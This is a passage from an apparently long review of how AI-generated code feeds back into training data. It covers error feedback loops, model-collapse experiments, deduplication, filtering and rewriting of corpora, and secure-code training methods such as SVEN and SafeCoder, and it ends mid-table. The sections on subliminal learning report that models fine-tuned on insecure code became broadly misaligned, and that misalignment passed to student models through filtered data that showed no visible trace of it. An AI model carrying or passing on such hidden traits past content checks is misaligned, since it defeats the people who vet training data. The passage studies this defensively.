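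These averages are low for the closest match in a whole repository. Many pull requests may have scored zero because they added no functions. If so, part of the gap could come from agents adding functions more often. The result also comes from a single project. But it fits a broader concern about training data, because a rewritten function can do the same job as the original without sharing much of its text. A filter that matches tokens would keep both, and if both had the same flaw, it would appear twice in the training data.

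The same thing can happen across projects when many people use the same model. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 83% of 225.8 million labelled commits and pull requests to Claude Code. Labels exaggerate its lead because other tools often leave no label, and the index counts different units for different agents. Even so, a few models evidently write much of the code, and a mistake that one of them often makes could appear as a correlated error in thousands of projects that never copied from each other.

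### How closely people review it

Review can remove flaws before publication, but the evidence on whether it is keeping up is mixed. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, contained more comments and more often led to revisions. By contrast, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that in the AI developers' open repositories, review comments per thousand lines fell between early 2024 and mid-2026, to 36% of their earlier level for pull requests with traces of AI and 46% for the others.

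The two results are compatible if code has grown faster than reviewing. In the open repositories, the median regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code as in early 2024. Reviewers could be writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more lines. Reviewers of Python pull requests in Huang and colleagues' data were also no harsher on agents than on people, and expressed less anger and disgust toward agents.

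### A simple model of the loop

A short formula shows when errors would build up. Let h be the error rate of human code, s the generated share of each new corpus, and e the error rate of the current corpus. A model trained on that corpus leads to published code with an error rate of a × e, where a is the factor by which the model and any later review change the rate. Then

next error rate = (1 − s)h + s·a·e

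Suppose the first corpus is entirely human, with h = 20%, and half of every later corpus is generated. If models add a fifth to the error rate (a = 1.2), the next rate is 10% + 12% = 22%. The one after that is 23.2%, followed by 23.9%, and the rate eventually settles at 25%. In general, as long as s·a is below 1, it settles at

(1 − s)h ÷ (1 − s·a)

| Effect of models on the error rate | 25% generated | 50% generated | 75% generated |
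|---|---|---|---|
| Halve it (a = 0.5) | 17% | 13% | 8% |
| Leave it unchanged (a = 1) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Add a fifth (a = 1.2) | 21% | 25% | 50% |

A model that accurately imitates its training data preserves the error rate, however much of that data comes from earlier models. The rate rises only if something amplifies the errors, and the effect of a small amplification grows quickly with the generated share. If the generated share times the amplification (s·a) reaches 1, the formula gives no stable rate below 100%. If models make fewer errors than their sources, the error rate in the corpus gradually falls.

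In practice, the value of a would differ between flaws, because a low temperature makes minority mistakes rarer and majority mistakes more common. If half of each new corpus came from models used at a temperature of 0.5, a flaw with a human rate of 30% would settle at about 17%, and one with a human rate of 70% at about 83%.

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) found a related pattern in image and text experiments where later models trained on the outputs of earlier ones. Social biases, such as gender bias in a model's predictions, grew less when the model's outputs more closely resembled random samples from its training data.

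The only estimates of *a* for code are rough. Comparing GPT-3.5 with Stack Overflow gives 1.05, but the difference from 1 could be chance. The model that Improta and colleagues trained on uncleaned functions gives 1.17, though its flaws were of different kinds from those in its training data. Neither estimate accounts for review before publication. For current agents, *a* could be well below 1 on flaws that post-training discourages, but above 1 in insecure repositories, where Sun and colleagues showed that agents copy existing flaws.

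### Model collapse

The formula describes average rates, but training on generated data can also eliminate a rare good practice by chance. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 examples of a task, and only one includes a particular security check. A perfect imitator includes the check in one output out of 1,000 on average. If it writes 1,000 new examples, there is a 37% chance that none of them has the check. In that case, a model trained only on those examples has no instance of the check to learn from.

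Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) traces its systematic study to Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who repeatedly trained several kinds of model, including the language model OPT, on output from earlier models. Errors accumulated over the generations, and rare events eventually disappeared from the output. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers need to keep adding human data.

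Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that these experiments threw away the old data in every round, whereas real corpora usually grow. When they kept the human data and added each generation's output to it, the damage stayed within a fixed limit. They proved this for linear regression, which fits a line or plane to data. The expected error grew in proportion to the number of rounds when new data replaced the old, but never exceeded π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error when the data accumulated.

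An example with a single flaw shows why. Suppose 30% of 1,000 human examples have the flaw, and a model that imitates its training data perfectly writes 1,000 new examples in each round. By chance, the flawed share of each batch differs slightly from the share in the data the model was trained on. If each batch replaces the last as training data, these differences add up, and after 100 rounds the share typically differs from 30% by about 14 percentage points. If the process continues long enough, either every example has the flaw or none does.

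If the batches accumulate, each has less influence than the one before. The first new batch makes up half of the data, the next a third, then a quarter. The variance in the flawed share is therefore at most

p(1 − p)/n × (1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + …) ≈ 0.645 × p(1 − p)/n

where p is the original share and n is the size of a batch. With p = 30% and n = 1,000, the share typically differs from 30% by no more than about 1.2 points, however many rounds there are.

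Accumulation limits these chance errors but not a consistent bias. Suppose 20% of the original programs are flawed, every batch is the same size, and the model's error rate is always 1.2 times that of its training data. With replacement, every program would be flawed by the ninth round. With accumulation, the corpus's error rate would be about 30% after ten rounds and 46% after 100, and still rising. The human data would stay in the corpus but make up a shrinking share of it.

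Later work has focused on how much human data a training loop needs. Song and colleagues describe a proof by Suresh and colleagues (2025) that keeping any fixed share of human data in each generation limits how far the model can drift. They also cite Ferbach and colleagues (2024), who showed that if people or a reward model select the outputs, repeated training moves the model towards what the selector prefers. Programmers select code too, since they mostly publish programs that appear to work. This could reduce ordinary bugs over time but do little about flaws that go unnoticed in use.

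Each new corpus of public code keeps some of the older human code and replaces some of it with generated code. Old repositories stay online, so a new crawl collects their human code again. But BigCode took only the latest version of each file for The Stack v2. A corpus built that way loses the human version of any file an agent has rewritten, unless another project has a copy.

### Five rounds of training on generated code

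Song and colleagues tested the loop on code, with four models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the current model wrote programs in response to a fixed set of prompts, a check selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those for 3,000 steps. No human code was added in the main runs. They compared five ways of selecting the programs:

- No check kept every program.
- The compile check kept programs that Python could compile. It is an external check.
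- The quality check, also external, rejected programs that were very short or repetitive.
- The perplexity check kept the programs to which the model itself gave the highest average probability. It is a self-check.
- The good-or-bad check, another self-check, compared the probabilities the model gave to the words "good" and "bad" when judging a program, and kept the top quarter.

After each round, the team tested the model on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems with extra tests. SantaCoder, the smallest model, started at 17.1% on HumanEval+ and 29.4% on MBPP+. Each table cell gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, then on MBPP+.

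| Check | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 10.9 | 7.3 / 7.4 | 6.7 / 0.8 | 7.3 / 1.9 |
| Compile | 9.2 / 10.3 | 6.7 / 5.3 | 5.5 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 3.7 | 7.9 / 3.4 |
| Quality | 9.2 / 18.3 | 7.3 / 5.8 | 6.7 / 3.4 | 6.7 / 3.7 | 6.1 / 6.9 |
| Perplexity | 7.9 / 14.3 | 7.3 / 10.1 | 7.3 / 4.2 | 7.3 / 6.6 | 6.1 / 3.2 |
| Good or bad | 11.0 / 6.1 | 7.9 / 6.1 | 7.3 / 4.8 | 6.1 / 1.9 | 10.4 / 5.8 |

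The larger models also ended below their starting scores under every check. These are their results before training and after five rounds:

| Check | StarCoder2-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Code Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.4 / 49.2 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 28.7 / 38.8 |
| None | 10.4 / 17.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 13.4 / 21.4 |
| Compile | 8.5 / 7.4 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 17.1 / 9.0 |
| Quality | 9.2 / 9.8 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 11.0 / 13.2 |
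| Perplexity | 8.5 / 11.4 | 8.5 / 10.1 | 13.4 / 17.5 |
| Good or bad | 12.2 / 6.6 | 12.2 / 7.1 | 15.9 / 14.8 |

The fall is large and consistent, but which check works best varies. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind needs external checks. Yet the good-or-bad self-check gave three of the four models their best final HumanEval+ scores, and StarCoder2 and Code Llama kept their best MBPP+ scores with no check.

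Many of these differences may be noise. The paper describes 200 attempts at each problem, but the HumanEval+ scores all correspond to whole numbers of its 164 problems, as if the model had tried each one once. SantaCoder's final scores of 7.3% and 10.4% would then mean it solved 12 and 17 problems.

The external checks were also weak. In one analysis of 500 programs from the first round, the compile check raised the share that passed a lenient running test from 55% to 88%, but this test also passed programs that stopped because a library was missing. The share that ran properly rose from 6% to only 12%. Neither external check tested whether a program did what the prompt asked, so an incorrect program could pass either one.

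### Rising approval and falling scores

Song and colleagues argue that a self-check can stop working as the model changes. Suppose the model writes program c with probability p(c), and the check accepts it with probability r(c). The accepted programs then have the distribution

q(c) = p(c) × r(c) ÷ Σ p(z) × r(z), with the sum over all programs z

If the check accepts everything the model is likely to write with the same probability, r cancels out and q equals p, so the next model learns from the same distribution as it would with no check. The same is true of an external check, such as a compiler, that accepts safe and unsafe code alike.

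In the paper's published tables, the acceptance rate rose only for the perplexity check. With SantaCoder, that rate rose in every round, from 16.7% to 23.5%, while the MBPP+ score fell from 14.3% to 3.2%. According to the paper's summary, the good-or-bad check approved programs more strongly while correctness fell, but that check kept exactly a quarter of the programs in every round, so its acceptance rate couldn't rise.

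Even this result is hard to interpret, because the paper also describes the perplexity check as keeping a fixed 25%. The pattern also did not hold for StarCoder2, whose acceptance rate ended almost where it began, or for Qwen, whose acceptance rate rose while its MBPP+ score improved from 4.5% to 10.1%. The argument about self-checks is sound in principle, but the experiment gives only limited evidence that it explains the decline.

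### What caused the decline

An ideal imitator that trained on a large sample of its own output would hardly change. But with no check, more than half of the total decline in HumanEval+ score came in the first round for three of the four models. This suggests that the training procedure, rather than a gradual build-up of errors, caused much of the decline.

One likely cause is overfitting, in which a model learns the details of a small training set at the expense of general skill. SantaCoder's training loss was around 0.05, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 95%, so it may have largely memorised the 5,000 programs. The paper does not report training a model in the same way on 5,000 human programs, so it does not show how much the scores would have fallen without generated code.

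Adding a little verified code didn't help. In a separate comparison, a model trained with no check on the generated code kept 36% of its starting score after five rounds. It kept 25% when programs were checked to confirm they could run, and 18% when 5% fresh verified examples were also added. This seems to conflict with the theory that human data stabilises the loop, but 5% is only 250 examples, and better examples might not have prevented the damage if the training procedure was causing most of it.

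### Ten generations in *Chasing Shadows*

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) ran a longer loop with a smaller model, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. They first trained it on 50,000 Python samples. The model then generated 50,000 new ones, which became the only training data for the next generation. They repeated this for ten generations.

Evertz and colleagues measured the perplexity of each generation's code using the first trained model. Both the average and the spread increased over the generations, so the code became steadily less like what the first model would have written. They warn that such a decline could introduce subtle bugs or vulnerabilities, but they did not run the generated programs or search them for flaws. Perplexity can't replace those checks, because it can be high for code that is unusual but correct and low for code that contains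 a common mistake.

BigCode had used StarCoder2 to generate the 50,000 starting samples and had kept those that passed when run. The experiment therefore shows how one model's output drifts from a filtered set of another model's output, not from human code.

The rising perplexity that Evertz and colleagues found is compatible with the rising approval in Song and colleagues' perplexity check. Evertz and colleagues scored every generation with the same model. In Song and colleagues' check, the scoring model changed along with the model that wrote the code, so a program could become more predictable to the current model while moving further from what the original model would have written.

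### From closed loops to real training data

Both experiments removed human code almost completely, which corresponds to s = 1 in the formula. They also used one small model at a time and at most 50,000 examples a round, whereas the training version of The Stack v3 has about 4.9 trillion tokens. Real corpora combine the work of many models with human code, and people test, edit and reject some of the output before publishing it. Developers then filter the corpus and post-train the model. These differences make a collapse like SantaCoder's unlikely in ordinary training.

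A slower increase in particular flaws is more plausible. Filters and ordinary tests do little to catch a security hole that causes no errors in normal use, and if a few widely used models share the mistake, adding more of their code won't make it less common. Neither of the closed experiments measured security flaws, so they can't show whether this happens.

Khosravani and Mockus name the feedback loop as a risk of generated code, but they counted commits and did not train any models. The other studies each cover one part of the route. For path traversal, researchers have found the suspicious use of `path.join` at every stage from the 2010 snippet to AI commits in public projects. They have yet to show that a later model writes the flaw more often because of those commits.

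Researchers could test this by training two models on the same recent crawl, one with the labelled AI commits and one with an equal amount of human code for the same tasks. They could then attack the programs each model wrote to see whether the generated code had changed the rate of the flaw. Unlabelled AI code would remain in both corpora, so the experiment would probably underestimate the effect.

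## Selecting and repairing training code

Developers can choose which code a model learns from, though they can't control what programmers and coding agents publish. They can drop duplicates, filter out suspect files, rewrite files with a model, or keep only programs that run. Researchers have tested all four methods by training models, but they rarely measured security. Three other ideas are still proposals: recording where code came from, replacing old files with later fixed versions, and correcting popular snippets before a crawler collects them.

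### Removing duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find by hash, but edited copies are harder. In *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, Allamanis (2018) used a detector that lists the names and literal values (such as numbers and quoted text) in each file. It treats two files as duplicates if their lists overlap by both more than 80% when repeated items are ignored and more than 70% when they are counted. Allamanis checked 200 of the matches by hand, and all were genuine.

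The detector compared every file with every other, which took five hours for 112,000 files on a 16-core machine. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files, so the same method would take more than 15,000 years for the 583 million distinct files in The Stack v2. Builders of large corpora instead compare hashes, which is faster but approximate. This method still needs a central index of all the files, and *SantaCoder* (2023) warns that such an index can be prohibitive for large datasets.

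The measured benefit of removing duplicates is modest. Allamanis trained a small next-token model on JavaScript without removing duplicates. It predicted 55.1% of tokens correctly in a test set that included near-copies of its training files, and 49.1% in one that didn't. A model trained on deduplicated files scored 49.2%, so the duplicates had inflated the first model's score without changing how well it handled new code. Removing duplicates also raised one model's score for naming functions from 44.7 to 46.0, but lowered another's accuracy at naming variables from 34.4% to 29.4%, perhaps because it had less data. *SantaCoder* cites later work in which removing near-duplicates improved code models more than removing exact copies alone. None of these results measures how often the models wrote bugs.

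Deduplication can raise or lower the base rate of a flaw. Suppose 1,000 projects have nearly the same file, and 900 have the repaired version while 100 (10%) have the flawed one. Removing exact copies leaves one copy of each version, so the flawed share rises to 50%. Removing near-duplicates leaves a single file, which is flawed or sound depending on the rule for choosing it. Cases like this may be common, since many of the near-duplicates in Allamanis's JavaScript data were different versions of the same file.

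Allamanis also suggests keeping the duplicates but giving each one less weight. If file i belongs to a group of cᵢ near-duplicates, then

loss = Σ (lossᵢ ÷ cᵢ) ÷ number of groups

The 1,000 files would together count as one file that is 10% flawed, but training would still have to process all of them. Choosing one file at random from each group has the same effect on average and takes less compute.

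Some developers check whole repositories for duplicates instead of individual files. DeepSeek-Coder's developers did this to keep projects intact, according to the survey *Mastering the Craft of Data Synthesis for CodeLLMs* (2024). With this method, copies of a library file with an orphan vulnerability could remain in thousands of otherwise dissimilar repositories.

### Filtering out suspect code

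Static analysis takes little computation because the tool only has to read the code. Filtering the training code with Semgrep more than halved the share of functions written by Improta and colleagues' model that were flagged. Security warnings made up 12% of the remaining warnings, compared with 7% without filtering. Training each version of the model took about 48 hours on three consumer graphics cards.

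A second experiment was much less informative. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran Bandit, a security checker for Python, on 113,811 functions and removed the 6,965 it flagged. They trained one copy of CodeT5, an older code model, on each version of the data and gave both copies five prompts that invite security mistakes. Most of the answers were too broken to judge. The main exceptions were the answers to a request to check whether a user exists in a database. The copy trained on all the functions pasted the name into the query, while the copy trained on the filtered set used placeholders, though neither function worked as written. Filtering was expected to have this effect, but one prompt isn't enough to show that it generally does.

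Other filters select for general code quality. Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, compared several of them with two rewriting steps. They took Python files from The Stack v2 and continued training Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, for 50 billion tokens, of which 8 billion were code. Only the code differed between runs. The gains are in percentage points on HumanEval and HumanEval+.

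| Step | Effect on the data | Gain | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | Removed 9.7% of files | Small | No GPUs needed |
| Style check (pylint) | Removed 34.3% of the rest | Just over 1 | No GPUs needed |
| Scoring by a model | Removed files scoring below 6 out of 10 | Less than 1 beyond the style check | 19,477 GPU hours |
| First rewrite, for style | Changed names, comments and structure | 7 to 9 | 23,703 GPU hours |
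| Second rewrite, for content | Made programs complete and more efficient | 5 to 6 more | Not given |

Fujii and colleagues dropped the scoring step because it gained so little for the compute it used. A large model can instead score a sample of the code, and small classifiers trained to predict its scores can rate the rest with less compute. Fujii and colleagues describe how Stack-Edu's developers had 500,000 pieces of code scored and used the resulting classifiers to cut about 450 billion tokens to 125 billion. Many developers combine methods. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) describes filtering with a compiler and a quality model, and *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes adding near-duplicate removal and running some of the code.

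Filters for general quality may do little about security. The scoring model in Fujii and colleagues' experiment rated code on ten criteria, including clear names, useful comments and error handling, but not on whether an attacker could misuse the program. A tidy copy of the 2010 file server might well pass. Jahanshahi and Mockus write that selecting code by popularity, measured in stars or forks, also appears ineffective.

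Filters may also cover only part of a corpus. Lozhkov and colleagues scanned source files for The Stack v2 for malware, but they did not scan documentation or posts from Stack Overflow's network, and pages of these kinds had helped to spread the path traversal flaw. The malware scan would not have detected that flaw, but a security filter applied to the same files would also have missed those pages.

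### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose 25 of the 100 examples in a pool of code are flawed, and a check removes 20 of them without removing any sound code. Five of the remaining 80 examples are flawed, or 6.25%. If two of the original 25 contain the same copied pattern, and the check doesn't detect it, both remain. The pattern's share of the pool then rises from 2% to 2.5%, and its share of the flawed examples rises from 8% to 40%.

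More generally, let f be the flawed share of the pool, r the share of flawed code that the check removes, and u the share with the unrecognised pattern. With no false alarms,

flawed share afterwards = f × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − f × r)

share with the pattern afterwards = u ÷ (1 − f × r)

False alarms make both results slightly worse. If the check also removed a tenth of the sound code, 6.9% of the pool would be flawed and 2.8% would have the pattern.

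The effect can be much larger for a single task. Suppose 40% of the file servers in a corpus have a flaw the check is designed to detect, 40% have a flaw it isn't designed to detect, and 20% are safe. If the check removes four fifths of the first group, the share with the second flaw rises from 40% to 59%. That flaw was tied for the most common version and now has a clear majority, so a model trained on the filtered data and sampled at a low temperature would write it nearly every time. The developers might not notice, because the same check would find no flaws in the filtered data.

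### Whether models need to see flawed code

Removing flawed code could also make a model worse at recognising it, but the filtering experiments didn't test this. Improta and colleagues measured how well their model wrote code, not how well it found flaws, and the model's earlier training had already included plenty of flawed code.

Most of the flawed code could probably be removed without much loss. A file that contains a flaw but no warning shows the model how people write the flaw, but not that it is a flaw. The model is more likely to learn that from a security notice, a commit message or a comment. On the page with the 2010 file server, for example, commenters explained the attack below the code, so a filter that discarded the whole page because of the code would also discard the explanation.

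In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, and the model became broadly misaligned, expressing harmful aims in conversations unrelated to programming. A version whose training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code did not become misaligned. This suggests that a model learns something different from insecure code when the surrounding text identifies it as insecure. The result concerns general behaviour, so it doesn't show how well either version could find a vulnerability.

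### Rewriting code with a model

Fujii and colleagues had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, rewrite weak files instead of discarding them. The first rewrite followed Google's style guide for Python. The second added missing dependencies, replaced slow algorithms and turned trivial snippets into more useful examples. The researchers kept the steps separate because the model tended to miss some instructions when given them all at once.

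The resulting dataset, SwallowCode, has 16.1 billion tokens. Llama-3.1-8B scored 17 points higher on HumanEval after training on SwallowCode than after the same amount of training on Stack-Edu. In a shorter experiment, Qwen2-7B scored about 10 points higher with SwallowCode, so the benefit isn't specific to Llama.

Part of the gain may have come from the larger model's programming skill, since a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the examples that an 8-billion-parameter model learned from. Fujii and colleagues argue that they weren't teaching the smaller model to follow instructions, because the data contained only code, but it could still have learned to program better. Comparing SwallowCode with programs the larger model wrote from scratch would help show how much the original human code contributed.

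The first rewriting step alone used as much computing as 15 of the experiment's training runs, though other developers can reuse the result. Rewriting also introduced some new errors. In a sample of 100,000 files, 0.73% had invalid syntax after the first rewrite and 0.46% after the second.

A more serious problem is that the trained model can pick up the rewriting model's habits. After the style rewrite, scores on MBPP, another set of Python problems, fell by about 10 points. The rewriting had standardised function names, and the trained model then used names that didn't match those in the tests. Fujii and colleagues stopped using MBPP because they thought the mismatch hid the model's real ability. But a programmer who needed a function with a particular name would have the same trouble.

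The same could happen with a security flaw. Neither rewriting prompt mentioned security, and Fujii and colleagues acknowledge that insecure patterns may remain. If the rewriting model tends to open files in an unsafe way, it could introduce that method into thousands of programs whose programmers had each done it differently. Their varied mistakes would become a correlated error, which correct examples are less likely to outweigh in training.

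### Keeping only code that runs

Running a program can reveal faults that reading it misses, but the results depend on what the test checks. In their review of training data and generated code, He and colleagues describe a registration page with three defects. It pastes the visitor's details into a database query, calls a function removed from newer versions of a library, and doesn't handle database errors. An ordinary test with the current library would probably find only the call to the removed function.

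If 30% of the programs that pass ordinary tests are unsafe, also testing them with an attack that catches 80% of the unsafe ones reduces that share to 8%. But someone has to write the attack, and it only detects the weakness it was written for.

Many programs also won't run without help, as Akhoundali and colleagues found with the file servers. The patched servers that passed the team's ordinary test and withstood its attacks would be good training examples, but the team did not train a model on them.

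The evidence on filtering model output is discouraging so far. In Song and colleagues' repeated-training experiments, models got worse even when they trained only on programs that compiled or ran, though the training procedure probably caused much of the decline. The experiments didn't test filtering programs by attacking them.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

All of these checks look for something wrong in the code. Cloud and colleagues found that generated data can also pass on traits with no visible connection to its content, an effect they call subliminal learning. They prompted a model to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. They kept only correctly formatted numbers and trained a second copy of the model on the lists. The second copy chose the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

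A model's preference for an animal or tree also passed to a student model through short Python programs, even after GPT-4.1 removed programs with even subtle references to it. In another test, a model misaligned by training on insecure code solved school mathematics problems. The researchers kept only solutions with correct answers and no sign of misalignment, but a student trained on them still picked up the trait. About 8% of its replies to neutral prompts were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

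The effect is strongest when the teacher and student start from the same base model, and a simplified calculation shows why. Let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's θ + d, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about J × d, where J contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

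s = η × Jᵀ × J × d

where η is the size of the step. The change in the student's weights therefore satisfies

d · s = η × ‖J × d‖² ≥ 0

The student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, or not at all, whether the input is a list of numbers or a program. This relies on both models having started at θ, because otherwise d would not be just the small change that produced the trait. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version for a sufficiently small training step.

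In their experiments with several GPT models, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, probably because they share the same starting weights. Later studies disagree about how strict the condition is:

- Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between models with different starting weights, data and designs, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of training runs produced a stronger preference than any control, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among those runs. With different starting weights and data order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.
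- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used numbers written by a Qwen model that preferred cats. A Qwen student then named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers, and a Llama student in a few percent.
- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo, an open family of models, in either direction.

The effect can also be fragile within one model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually faded if the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights, but their model had only 160 million parameters.

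*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills, like preferences, can pass between models. A Qwen model improved at counting letters by 16.8 points after training on the answers of a teacher that was better at it, and by 32.5 points in a modified version of the experiment. A model from another family didn't improve.

A model that rewrites text can also pass its preferences to a model trained on the result. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a model to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects. They used a second model to reject paraphrases that changed the meaning. A student trained on the rest chose dolphins 19 points more often than one trained on neutral paraphrases. The effect was about as large when the original sentences insulted dolphins. This is less likely to have happened with SwallowCode, because the model that rewrote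 the code and the model trained on it had different sizes and starting weights. A company that rewrites its corpus with one model and then trains another from the same base would be at greater risk.

None of these studies tested whether a tendency to write a particular security flaw can spread through code that doesn't contain the flaw. If it can, scanning that code for vulnerabilities would not catch it. The risk is probably greatest when a company trains a model on output from another model with the same base model, and smaller for public code that comes from many different models.

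### Recording where code came from

Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking the origins of models and data, since inspecting the content may not be enough. Gisler and colleagues add that developers could test the model that generated the data for unwanted traits. For code, a developer could record each file's source, the date of its first known commit and any trace of a coding tool. Generated code could then have a lower weight in the training loss. If s is the generated share of the corpus and each generated file has weight w, the effective share becomes

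w × s ÷ (w × s + 1 − s)

If half the corpus is generated and generated code gets a quarter of the weight of human code, it makes up 20% of the total training weight. Suppose human code has an error rate of 20% and each model's error rate is 1.2 times that of its training data. Over many generations, the weighted error rate of the training data would settle at 21%, compared with 25% if all code were weighted equally. But if each model's error rate were half that of its training data, the same weighting would raise the long-run rate from 13% to 18%. Developers would therefore need to know how reliable the generated code was before deciding what weight to give it.

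Nobody has shown that such weighting improves a model's code. Many tools don't label the code they generate, and The Stack v2 often names the wrong source for copied files. Dates can help, because people must have written any code that predates capable coding models, but a strict cutoff would exclude examples of newer libraries and still include the 2010 file server. He and colleagues point out that outputs can't be reliably traced to their sources when companies don't disclose their training data, so outside researchers can't easily test these ideas on commercial models.

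### Replacing old files with fixed versions

Jahanshahi and Mockus propose updating a corpus instead of deleting from it. A program would search World of Code for newer versions of each file, as their audit did, and keep replacing the file until it found no newer version. Looking up hashes takes little compute, and the archive already exists.

Replacing unsafe code with a fixed version keeps an example of the task in the corpus. Suppose 30 of 100 user lookups are unsafe and ten of those have a known fix. Deleting the ten leaves 20 unsafe lookups out of 90, or 22%. Replacing them leaves 20 out of 100, or 20%, and gives the model ten more safe examples to imitate.

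The main limitation is that most flawed files have no recorded fix. Even where newer versions exist, the program has to choose between them. In the sample from the full Stack v2, 788,059 files had a total of 1,462,363 newer versions, almost two each, because different projects had changed the same file in different ways. One project may have repaired the flaw while another only added a feature. Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest applying all updates, since commit messages don't always mention a fix. They accept that some updates will introduce new bugs but expect the overall quality to improve, though they have not tested this by training a model on the updated files.

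### Correcting popular snippets at the source

Someone could also fix a popular snippet before more people copy it. This would help programmers and the models that later learn from them, and coding agents could use the repaired code straight away. Finding the people who can make the change is the difficult part. Most of the popular projects that Jallow and colleagues contacted made a fix, but few of those that Akhoundali and colleagues contacted did. A fix can also be incomplete, as the remaining hole in Mozilla's file server shows.

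Projects rarely update copied code, so crawlers will still collect old copies after the original is corrected. Version replacement can use the corrected original to replace copies of the whole file, but a developer would have to use a clone detector to find snippets inside larger files and repair them separately. Researchers have not measured how much such repairs change what later models write.

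## Teaching models to tell flawed code from sound code

Developers can leave flawed code in a corpus and change what the model learns from it by labelling it, pairing it with its fix, or penalising the model for writing it. Training still exposes the model to programmers' mistakes, but pushes it towards sound code.

### Labels for good and bad lines

The simplest way to do this is conditional training. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored every line of the training code and put a special token before it, one token for good lines and another for bad ones. The model trained on labels and lines together, with the usual loss:

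loss = −log p(label₁, line₁, label₂, line₂, …)

To generate code, the researchers started the model off with the "good" token.

Suppose 30 of 100 user lookups in the training data are unsafe and a checker recognises 24 of them. The other 76 get the "good" label, although six are unsafe. A model that imitates this data perfectly will, when given the "good" label, write an unsafe lookup 6 times in 76, or about 8% of the time. Deleting the 24 recognised lookups would give the same rate. Labelling therefore has the same weakness as filtering, since any flaw the checker misses counts as good. Labelling may still be better because the model also learns from the 24 files with recognised flaws, including from the unsafe lookups themselves.

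Korbak and colleagues tested conditional training on offensive text, personal information and Python style. For the Python task, they trained 124-million-parameter models on 1.5 million files and used a tool to count how often each line broke Python's official style guide. Conditional training reduced the violations, but filtering reduced them further. Ordinary imitation training gave better HumanEval scores than conditional training. Only filtering matched ordinary training's scores, and it did so when each model had 100 attempts at a problem. Conditional training worked much better for offensive text, cutting the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

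Labels also worked better when the researchers used them throughout training than when they added them only for the last half or tenth. The difference was clearest for offensive text and personal information.

The method would probably work less well on security flaws than the Python result suggests. A style checker can find nearly every breach of its rules by reading the file, so the Python labels were accurate. Labels for vulnerabilities would contain many more mistakes.

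### Pairs of flawed and fixed code

He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, applied a similar label to security. A comment saying that the following code was secure made no difference in their tests. Fine-tuning the whole model with such comments as labels didn't work either and ruined the model's general coding ability. Their system, SVEN, replaces the comment with a trained prefix, a series of numbers that the model processes before the programmer's code. One prefix steers the model toward secure code and another toward vulnerable code. Training adjusts only the prefixes, which add about 0.1% to the number of parameters.

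The training data consists of 803 pairs of functions, each from before and after a security fix. Most of the code in a pair is identical, so SVEN treats the changed part separately. There, it raises the probability of the fixed tokens under the secure prefix and of the flawed tokens under the vulnerable one. It also compares the two prefixes on each changed token:

−log [p(token | matching prefix) ÷ (p(token | matching prefix) + p(token | other prefix))]

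This term shrinks as the repaired tokens become more likely under the secure prefix than under the vulnerable one. On the unchanged code, SVEN penalises any departure from the original model's probabilities so that the model keeps its programming skill.

SafeCoder, which He, Vero and colleagues (2024) present in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, has no prefixes. It changes the model's own weights during instruction tuning, the stage of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. In one of its training pairs, the flawed function creates an encryption key of 1,024 bits and the fixed one a key of 2,048 bits. SafeCoder adds up two losses over the changed tokens:

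loss = −Σ log p(token in the fix) − Σ log(1 − p(token in the flaw))

In the user lookup, let q again be the probability of the flawed token and 1 − q the probability of the sound one. The loss is −2 log(1 − q), which is 0.71 at q = 0.3, 0.21 at q = 0.1 and 0.02 at q = 0.01. Lowering q keeps reducing this loss until the model never writes the flaw, whereas in imitation training, lowering q below the human rate of 30% increased the loss.

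| Model and method | Secure programs | HumanEval, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
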